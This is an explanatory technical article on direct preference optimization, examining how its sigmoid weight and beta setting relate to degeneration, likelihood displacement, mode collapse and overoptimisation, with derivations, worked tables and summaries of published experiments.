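# Whether direct preference optimization avoids mode collapse, and why preferred responses can become less likely

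## How direct preference training works, and five ways it can go wrong

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labeled as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function, so it requires no reward model and no sampling from the language model during training.

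DPO took a few months to catch on. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that people needed until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then led to much further work. Developers still use DPO, and Lambert lists Olmo 3, from November 2025, as a recent example, though he sees DPO as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

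Researchers later found that DPO could make a model less likely to give the responses that annotators had preferred, that it could narrow the range of a model's answers, and that longer training could make a model worse. Rafailov and colleagues had made two statements in the original paper about what protects a model from going wrong. Judging those statements requires distinguishing several kinds of failure that researchers often conflate.

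### Probabilities, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

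$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that position. The symbol $\pi$ is the *policy*, the usual name for a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The probability of a whole response is tiny even for ordinary text, so researchers track changes in its logarithm. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log probability of about −69. If the log probability falls by 10, the response has become roughly 22,000 times less likely.

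Before preference training, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect good responses and adjust the model to raise the log probability of each one. DPO starts from the resulting model and keeps a frozen copy of it, called the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss measures changes in log probability relative to this copy.

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ ($w$ for winner, $l$ for loser). In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the supervised fine-tuned model generates both responses, and people choose between them. Practice often departs from this recipe. For their own dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, whose 170,000 dialogues each end in two responses from an unidentified large model. They had no access to that model,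 so they fine-tuned another one on only the preferred responses and used it as their reference model. Lambert says that most recent DPO work uses labels from a strong model instead of a person.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation begins with an assumption about where the labels come from. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons, supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their scores:

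$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the gap is 2. The whole method relies on the fact that the chance depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it.

RLHF treats the score as a reward and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

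The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the trained policy produces. The divergence is zero when the trained and reference policies are identical, and grows as the trained policy favours responses that are rare under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ and putting both terms under one average turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

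$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big], \qquad q(y \mid x) = e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $q$ is the reference policy reweighted by reward. It is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by that sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one, at the cost of an extra $-\log Z(x)$ that does not depend on $\pi$. What remains is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the normalised distribution. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments coincide, so the best policy is

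$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

How sharply this policy concentrates on high-reward responses depends on $\beta$ and on the rewards. As a recipe the formula is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

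The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference of their scores. The chance that an annotator prefers one response to another now involves only the probabilities of those two responses under two policies. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and asking for the parameters that make the recorded labels most likely, gives the DPO loss:

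$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The *log-ratio* $h_\theta(y)$ compares the trained policy with the reference on one response. Beta times the log-ratio is the *implicit reward*. A pair's *margin* is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Training lowers the loss by widening margins. A *sigmoid weight* between 0 and 1 scales each pair's gradient and shrinks as the pair's margin grows.

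Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the rewriting loses no generality. As long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function corresponds to exactly one implicit reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the equivalence no longer strictly holds once training involves constraints such as early stopping or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Real training runs nearly always involve such constraints, so the derivation is better evidence of what DPO is designed to optimize than of what a particular run will produce.

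### Five outcomes

*Degeneration*, in which the policy produces broken or meaningless text, is the easiest failure to recognise. Reading samples is often enough to find it. Automatic checks include measuring the share of repeated phrases in a response and the probability a separate language model assigns to the text.

*Mode collapse* means that the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few responses, or a few kinds of response, which may still be fluent. A single sample can't reveal it, so one has to draw many responses to the same prompt and count how many differ, or estimate the entropy of the distribution, which is high when probability is spread out and low when it is concentrated. *MIRO* (2025), a paper on image generators, compares the entropy of the trained model with that of its reference. A drop in entropy alone doesn't establish mode collapse, because a model that stops giving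 wrong answers to a sum also has lower entropy. The comparison must also use the same sampling temperature for both models, because changing the temperature makes any model's output more or less varied without any training.

*Likelihood displacement* occurs when the loss falls while the mean log probability of the preferred training responses also falls. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the drop in the probability of preferred responses that earlier work had often observed during training. Measuring it requires no sampling, only the log probabilities of known responses before and after training. The responses the method is meant to favour can become less likely because, as Lambert points out, the loss depends only on the margin, which widens whenever the log probability of the dispreferred response falls faster than that of the preferred one.

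Whether displacement is harmful depends on the data. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes that in mathematics or coding the preferred response may be a human demonstration, and its probability should then rise or at least hold steady. The paper adds that in other settings the ideal behaviour is unclear. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, lowering the probability of both could be an improvement.

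*Overoptimisation* occurs when further training improves the training objective but makes true quality worse. Detecting it requires a measure of quality that the training did not use. Rafailov and colleagues had an ideal one in their experiment on film reviews, where the sentiment classifier that produced the preference labels could also score the results. For summaries and dialogue, they used GPT-4 as a judge. On one set of summary comparisons, it agreed with human raters 67% of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (65%). On dialogue, the model's win rate declined slightly during training, and they asked in their closing discussion whether this was overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) treated overoptimisation as an established problem for DPO and related methods that train on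 fixed datasets, and aimed to reduce it.

*Drift* is movement of the policy away from the reference, including on responses that appear in no training pair. The natural measure is the KL divergence, which is averaged over the policy's own output and so includes changes that can't be seen in the training pairs. In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues computed it after every 100 training steps, across 22 runs of various methods. Some drift is necessary, because a policy with zero KL divergence from its reference has learned nothing. Drift becomes a concern when it is large relative to the gain in quality, or when probability moves to responses that nobody has evaluated.

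A constructed example shows how much these outcomes can differ. Suppose one prompt has a preferred response, a dispreferred response, many other good responses (such as paraphrases of the preferred one) and some gibberish. The table gives their probabilities under the reference policy and three possible trained policies.

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
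| Other good responses, together | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Dispreferred response | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gibberish, together | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.59 |

All three policies make the preferred response ten times as likely as the dispreferred one, so their loss is identical. Policy A is fluent but has collapsed, since nine in ten of its samples are the same text. Under policy B, the preferred response is only a third as likely as before, but B is still the best of the three for most purposes because the lost probability went to equally good paraphrases. Policy C shows both displacement and degeneration. It is also overoptimised, because its loss is lower than the reference's but its output is far worse. The KL divergence distinguishes C from the other two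 but hardly distinguishes A from B. The KL figures assume that proportions within each group stay the same.

Other combinations are possible. A model that emits a different string of random words each time is degenerate but has not collapsed. A model that has learned annotators' preference for long answers and pads everything it writes may be overoptimised but still fluent and varied. The example leaves out how training works. Changing the probability of one response in a neural network also changes the probabilities of others, so training cannot move the network to an arbitrary column, and only experiments can show which outcomes occur.

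Some experiments find several of these problems at once. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model had ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on off-policy data (responses the model did not generate itself). During DPO, preferred and unseen responses both became less likely, which is displacement, while probability shifted toward the sequence formed by the model's top token at each position, the kind of concentration that leads to collapse.

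Loose terminology adds to the confusion. The abstract of *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* uses the term "degenerate policies" and gives an extreme case in which the probability of preferred responses goes to zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses the heading "Confidence Degeneration" for the falling likelihood of preferred responses. Both terms refer to displacement, which does not necessarily cause a policy to write broken text.

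### What Rafailov and colleagues claimed

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) mention mode collapse when describing RLHF, before they introduce DPO. They say that the KL constraint keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, maintains diversity, and helps by "preventing mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". They do not mention DPO's sigmoid weight in that passage, which concerns the RLHF objective.

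The DPO paper's introduction credits the method's per-example weight with preventing "the model degeneration that we find occurs with a naive probability ratio objective". Later, the paper says only that a version without the weight *can* cause degeneration. As evidence, it prints samples from a model trained with unlikelihood, which raises the log probability of preferred responses and lowers that of dispreferred ones without this weight. Asked to summarise Reddit posts, the model repeated the word "when" for line after line. The paper leaves unlikelihood out of its summarisation and dialogue experiments for this reason.

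Those samples are repetitive within each response, which is evidence of degeneration. They can't show mode collapse, which is sameness across many responses to one prompt, because the paper prints only one response for each of two prompts. Wolfe, in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a popular explanation of the method, says only that the policy tends to degenerate without the weight.

The claim that the weight prevents mode collapse combines these two statements, taking the mechanism from one and the outcome from the other. Rafailov and colleagues neither argue for this claim nor test it by measuring diversity.

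Their actual statement about mode collapse does not automatically carry over to DPO either. In RLHF, the KL penalty is an explicit term, averaged over the responses the policy currently produces. The DPO loss has no such term. Liu and colleagues describe the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference policy. That is accurate for the derivation, but the loss compares the two policies only on the responses in the training pairs. In the table above, a collapsed policy, a harmlessly displaced one and one that mostly writes gibberish all had the same loss.

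## What the sigmoid weight does to each training step

At each training step, the gradient of the loss determines the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters. The sigmoid weight, which Rafailov and colleagues credited with preventing degeneration, is one factor in that gradient, so a short calculation gives its effect on a single step. Experiments are needed to show whether that effect is large enough to prevent degeneration, or whether it influences mode collapse at all, but few have changed the weight alone.

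### The gradient of the loss

For one pair with margin $m = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$.

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma'(z)/\sigma(z)$. Because $\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, this simplifies to $-(1-\sigma(z))$, which equals $-\sigma(-z)$. Setting $z = \beta m$ and applying the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\;\sigma(-\beta m)\;\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

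The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the sigmoid weight. Each gradient descent step pushes the log probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down.

The original DPO paper contains two versions of this formula, and the one in its main text agrees with the derivation above. The appendix starts from a loss with the two responses swapped and ends with $\sigma(+\beta m)$ as the weight, which would grow with the margin. The main text has the right sign because the curve $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ flattens as $m$ increases, so the weight must shrink. At a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 20, the main text gives a weight of 0.12 and the appendix 0.88.

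The reference policy is frozen, so its probabilities have no gradient and drop out of the square bracket. They remain only in $m$, which appears only in the weight. Replacing the weight with a constant therefore removes the reference from the gradient, leaving a constant times the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. The model would still start from the reference policy's parameters, but no later step would depend on how far it had moved from them. An experiment that removes the weight from DPO thus removes both the weighting of examples and the reference's influence on later steps.

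### The weight at different margins

Margins are differences of natural logarithms, measured in nats. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one by about 2.7. The table gives the weight for several margins and the corresponding change in those odds since the start of training.

| Margin (nats) | Odds multiplied by | Weight at β = 0.01 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 1 |
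|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁸ | 0.45 | 0.12 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.38 | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

At a beta of 0.1, the odds have to shift by a factor of about 500 million before the weight falls to 0.12. Long responses easily produce a shift this large. If each token of a 200-token response gains 0.1 nats, making it about 10% more likely, the whole response gains 20 nats, which is a factor of about 500 million.

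The developer controls how strongly the weight reduces updates by choosing beta, which appears in the gradient both as a multiplier and inside the weight. *ξ-DPO* (2026) makes the same point about a related loss without a reference policy, where a larger beta makes the gradient decay more sharply on pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin and strengthens the updates on pairs in the wrong order. As beta approaches zero, the weight stays close to one half whatever the margin, and DPO behaves like the unweighted objective with a very small learning rate.

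The sigmoid weight slows the margin's growth more as training continues. Suppose, for simplicity, that the term in square brackets keeps a constant size and that the optimiser takes plain gradient steps. The margin then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, whereas with a constant weight it would grow in proportion to the number of steps. At a beta of 0.1, reaching a margin of 20 nats takes about twice as many steps as it would with the weight fixed at its initial 0.5. Reaching 50 nats takes about 15 times as many, and reaching 100 nats takes about 1,100 times as many.

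The weight can become very small but is always positive, so it slows the growth of the margin but never reverses it. The squared loss of identity preference optimization (IPO), by contrast, reduces the margin once it passes a target.

The weight also depends only on the margin, so it does not reflect likelihood displacement. If the preferred response gains 10 nats and the dispreferred one loses 10, the margin is 20 and the weight is 0.12 at a beta of 0.1. If the preferred response instead loses 40 nats and the dispreferred one loses 60, the margin and weight are the same, even though the preferred response has become about 10¹⁷ times less likely.

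In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked the weight while training Llama-3-8B on the helpfulness and harmlessness portions of Anthropic's dialogue data, using several fixed values of beta. The weight stayed relatively high at first, then declined and settled at a lower level. Larger betas made the early decline faster, as the formula predicts.

Their measurements also show that the gradient can grow while the weight shrinks. In one DPO run, the average gradient norm before clipping was about 30 over the first 83 steps and about 90 over the rest of training. Over the same two periods, the weight fell from 0.5 to roughly 0.39, as inferred from a curvature statistic they report. The gradients inside the square bracket must have grown by more than the weight shrank, so the assumption of a constant bracket fails in practice. Common optimisers such as Adam further reduce the weight's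 slowing effect because they divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If the weights of all pairs shrink together, this division cancels much of the slowdown, but differences in weight between pairs remain.

### What the original experiments compared

In the three experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-2-large continued film reviews with positive sentiment as the goal, GPT-J summarised Reddit posts and Pythia-2.8B answered user queries. The comparison that bears on the weight is with the unlikelihood baseline, which maximises

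$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

The film review experiments used four values of the coefficient $\alpha$: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. When $\alpha$ is 1, the method is exactly DPO with a constant weight. Smaller values lower the dispreferred response's probability less strongly.

The name comes from Welleck and colleagues (2019). *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* proposed the method to make language models less repetitive. Its loss adds a term $-\log(1-p)$ for each token the model should avoid, where $p$ is that token's probability. Once $p$ is small, this term is nearly flat and stops pushing $p$ down. The DPO baseline instead minimises $\log p$, which pushes equally hard however small $p$ becomes. This baseline produced the kind of repetition that the original method was meant to reduce.

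Rafailov and colleagues attributed the baseline's failure on summaries and dialogue to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. That diagnosis fits the formula, since a log probability has no lower limit and the objective doesn't constrain where the lost probability goes. It also suggests that the term for dispreferred responses caused the failure. A smaller $\alpha$ might have reduced the problem, but they report results across different values of $\alpha$ only for film reviews.

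For that experiment they plotted each model's average reward from the sentiment classifier against its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO used the classifier itself as its reward. Beta ranged from 0.05 to 5 in the DPO runs, and the target KL divergence ranged from 3 to 12 nats in the PPO runs.

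This plot gives only indirect evidence about collapse. A policy that always gave the same response would have a KL divergence equal to minus the log probability of that response under the reference, which is 69 nats for the 100-token example in the previous section. A model within 12 nats of its reference can't have collapsed that far, but it could still have lost most of its variety. If a policy kept only responses that made up one thousandth of the reference's probability, in the same relative proportions, its KL divergence would be 6.9 nats.

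On summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. When the same models summarised news articles, which they had not trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries at temperature 0 and PPO won 26%. DPO also held up better at high sampling temperatures, where PPO could fall to the level of the base model. This may be robustness, as Rafailov and colleagues present it, but a model that has narrowed its distribution to a few good summaries would also give similar output at low and high temperatures, and we can't tell from win rates which explanation is right.

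There is no direct measure of variety, so the best hint comes from the unlikelihood samples, which Rafailov and colleagues drew at temperature 1.0. That setting leaves the model's distribution unchanged. A long run of the word "when" therefore means that the model gave the word a high probability at each step, and a second sample would probably have looked much the same. This is weak evidence that the unweighted model had collapsed as well as degenerated, but no evidence that the weighted model stayed diverse.

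The comparison also changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of the weight. Unlikelihood does not scale down its updates over training, weights every pair equally, and has no reference policy. Its updates are larger at the same learning rate, because DPO multiplies its gradient by beta and by the weight. The unlikelihood run might therefore degenerate only because it moves further in the same number of steps. A cleaner test would give the unweighted objective its own learning rate and stop it at the same KL divergence as the DPO run.

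### Separating the weight from the reference policy

The nearest thing to a clean test comes from machine unlearning, where developers try to make a model forget part of its training data. A simple method, gradient ascent, lowers the log probability of the text to be forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, took the DPO loss and deleted the preferred response. For a text $y$ with log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$, the gradient of the resulting loss is

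$$2\,\sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the text becomes less likely. With a beta of 0.1, the weight is 0.24 once the text's log-probability has dropped by 20 nats. Both methods make the same text less likely, so comparing them isolates the effect of the weight, including the reference policy it depends on.

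Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and the weighted loss on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has learned the biographies of 200 fictitious authors and must forget some of them. In a run that targeted 5% of the authors, gradient ascent soon destroyed the model's general usefulness. The model's KL divergence from its initial version rose fast, and it began to write gibberish. With the weighted loss, the model stayed useful for longer and gave more sensible output. Combined with ordinary training on the data to be kept, the weighted loss could make the model forget half of the authors, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. Zhang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that the weighted loss approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, and that it turns into gradient ascent as beta goes to zero.

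This is the best support for the original claim about degeneration, but it only shows that the weight delays the failure. Zhang and colleagues think that some divergence may be unavoidable. The result doesn't extend to mode collapse, because they use "catastrophic collapse" to mean a drastic loss of usefulness, and their tests don't measure variety. It also applies only partly to DPO. In their loss, the weight falls when the text being pushed down has become unlikely, whereas in DPO it falls only when the margin grows. If both responses in a pair lose 50 nats, the margin stays at zero and the weight stays at 0.5.

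In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) kept the sigmoid but removed the reference policy, so the weight depended on the raw gap between the two responses' log probabilities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to some 800 instructions with GPT-4's answers. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers, was 7.6% before preference training, 12.8% with the reference-free loss and 16.3% with DPO. The reference-free model's answers were about twice as long as the DPO model's.

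A model can improve without the reference policy, at least with a suitable beta. The best beta for the reference-free loss was 100, compared with 0.01 for DPO. At 100, the weight falls from 0.99 when the dispreferred response leads by 0.05 nats to 0.007 when the preferred one leads by the same amount, so training nearly stops on a pair once its order is right. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest another explanation. They prove that the reference-free loss corresponds to maximising reward plus beta times the entropy of the policy, and think that higher entropy probably helps to prevent degeneration. Their results don't show which explanation is right.

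The same paper reports degeneration with both the weight and the reference policy in place. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained two models with DPO at five values of beta. Scores generally improved as beta fell from 0.1, but at 0.005 the Mistral model's score dropped from 16.3 to 12.4, and the results table lists the other model, Tulu 2, as "degenerate" instead of giving a score. They had chosen each checkpoint by its loss on held-out pairs, so the failure was not visible in that loss. The failure makes sense given how slowly the weight decays at that beta, where a margin of 100 nats lowers it only to 0.38.

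Besides a small beta, using a different model as the reference can lead to degeneration. When Liu, Liu and Cohan trained Tulu 2 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, training degenerated at a beta of 0.1, but not at 1 or 10. The policy and the reference differ from the start, so the initial margins aren't zero and the weight no longer measures how far training has moved the policy. These runs contradict the claim in the DPO paper's introduction that the weight "prevents" degeneration, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that a version without the weight can degenerate.

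Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), an older method, has a weight that really does switch off. In the version for human feedback, *SLiC-HF* (2023), Zhao and colleagues use a hinge loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Every pair has weight 1 until the preferred response leads by $\delta$, and weight 0 after that. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that this lead is the difference between raw log probabilities, with no reference policy. The method also adds a supervised term that raises the probability of good responses.

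In experiments by Qu and colleagues, SLiC-HF reached a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 19.2% for DPO and 6.8% before preference training. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 12.5%, 17.2% and 8.5%. A model can evidently stay usable without a smooth sigmoid, though DPO does better. The gap between the two methods can't be attributed to the shape of the weight, because they also differ in the reference policy and the supervised term.

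### Changing the weight on purpose

Two later papers changed how DPO weights its pairs but little else. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each pair's loss by $p^{\gamma}$, where $p = \sigma(\beta m)$ is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the recorded preference. With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.05$, pairs with strongly negative margins count for less than in DPO. At $\beta m = -5$, for example, the weight is about 0.58 instead of 0.99. The change raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% for a Mistral model.

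They also tried the opposite, a factor of $(1-p)$, which emphasizes misordered pairs even more than DPO does. That version did worse than DPO. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the exponent was 1 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Still, the result counts against the idea that DPO works because it emphasizes misordered pairs. Some of those pairs may have wrong labels.

Qu and colleagues tried to prevent the weight from decaying during training. Their method adjusts beta, lowering it when the margin $m$ grows, to hold the average of $\beta m$ near 0.4 and so keep the weight near 0.40. The length-controlled win rate rose from 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3-8B. Schedules that changed beta along a fixed curve, regardless of the margin, raised the win rate by about one point at most.

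This change helped by this measure, although one would expect it to do harm if the decay of the weight were protecting the model. But the full multiplier, beta times the weight, still falls in proportion to $1/m$, because the method holds beta near $0.4/m$. The gradient norm was about 73, compared with about 90 in ordinary DPO. The main thing the controller removes is the difference in weight between pairs in the same batch, because a smaller beta flattens the sigmoid.

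The same paper shows how much a fast-decaying weight can hurt performance. With a fixed beta of 0.01, DPO scored 19.2% on Llama-3-8B. At 0.1 it scored 8.7%, and at 0.8 it scored 6.6%, slightly below the model before preference training. Both papers use judges' ratings of single responses, so they test whether reweighting improves answers but not how it affects their variety.

### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

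A model can have a high margin and still find the dispreferred response more likely, because the margin measures change relative to the reference policy, which may have favoured that response by a wide gap. Suppose the gap was 20 nats and training has since closed 15 of them. At a beta of 0.1, the weight has already fallen to 0.18, but the model still gives the dispreferred response about 150 times the probability of the preferred one. When the two become equally likely, the weight is 0.12. If the initial gap was 100 nats, the weight falls below 0.0001 before the preferred response becomes the more likely one.

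Chen and colleagues state this as a theorem. If the reference favours the dispreferred response by $c$ nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For 20 nats and a beta of 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127. They define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response is at least as likely as the other. It was below 60% on common datasets for most of the preference-trained models they examined. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42% on one validation set, or 54% after correcting for length. The correction matters because preferred responses tend to be longer and longer texts have lower probabilities. They estimate that perfect optimisation of the DPO objective would have given about 99%, taking the median across values of beta.

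Chen and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B to see how each model's ranking of the two responses in a pair changes during training. They used Anthropic's dialogue data and three random seeds per model. The loss fell steadily, but few rankings flipped. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. Most of the progress came from widening the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

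They do not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and a model can write well without ranking two given texts correctly. But the result does limit what we can say the weight does. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as giving more emphasis to pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order. That is correct, but the model samples from its probabilities, and a pair can get little weight even when the model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the preferred one.

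Liu, Liu and Cohan found that a smaller beta keeps the sigmoid weight high for longer and corrects the ranking of more pairs. Tulu 2 ranked 44% of held-out pairs correctly before DPO. After training, it ranked 46% correctly at a beta of 0.1, 61% at 0.01 and 68% at 0.005, but the model degenerated in the 0.005 run.

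## How concentrated the policy that minimises the loss is

The sigmoid weight slows training as margins grow, but it doesn't change which policy minimises the loss. If that policy puts almost all its probability on a few responses, slower training only postpones mode collapse. How concentrated the policy is depends on what the labels record. If the data give the exact share of people who prefer each response to each other one, finite margins minimise the loss, and a short formula describes the resulting policy. Real datasets often have a single label per pair, and then no finite margin is large enough to minimise the loss.

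### From an 80% majority to a million to one

Consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and suppose that 80% of people prefer the first. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between their rewards is the logarithm of the odds, $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$. Dividing the formula for the best policy at one response by the same formula at the other removes the sum $Z(x)$ and leaves

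$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y_1$. The first factor is 1 here, so the odds are $4^{1/\beta}$. At a beta of 1, the policy gives the first response four times as often as the second, which matches the raters. At a beta of 0.1, the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one.

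Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a version of this result and describe it as mode collapse towards the majority's choice. They put the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO, so the optimal policy raises people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. They use the example of a survey question about reducing income inequality, whose four answers are favoured by 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people. If these shares are the answers' Bradley-Terry strengths and the reference policy gives all four equal probability, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 gives the most popular answer 99.996% of the time.

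The odds depend heavily on the size of the majority as well as on beta:

| Share preferring the first response | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 1.5 | 55 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 7.4 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 80% | 4 | 1 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁶⁰ |

Slocum and colleagues argue that the optimal policy would also remove harmless variety, using one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if a person barely prefers it. This is about right at a beta of 0.01, where a 51% preference for a word becomes a 98% chance of using it. At a beta of 0.1 the chance is only 60%, so much of the variation between near-equivalent words would survive.

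A developer may also want amplification. Suppose the second response contains an arithmetic slip that one rater in five overlooks. A policy that matched the raters would repeat the slip 20% of the time. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dialogue dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and they acknowledge that much of this disagreement is probably noise, in which case favouring the majority works like taking a vote. The calculation is therefore evidence of harm only where the minority has a different taste or opinion, and the loss cannot distinguish those cases from mistakes.

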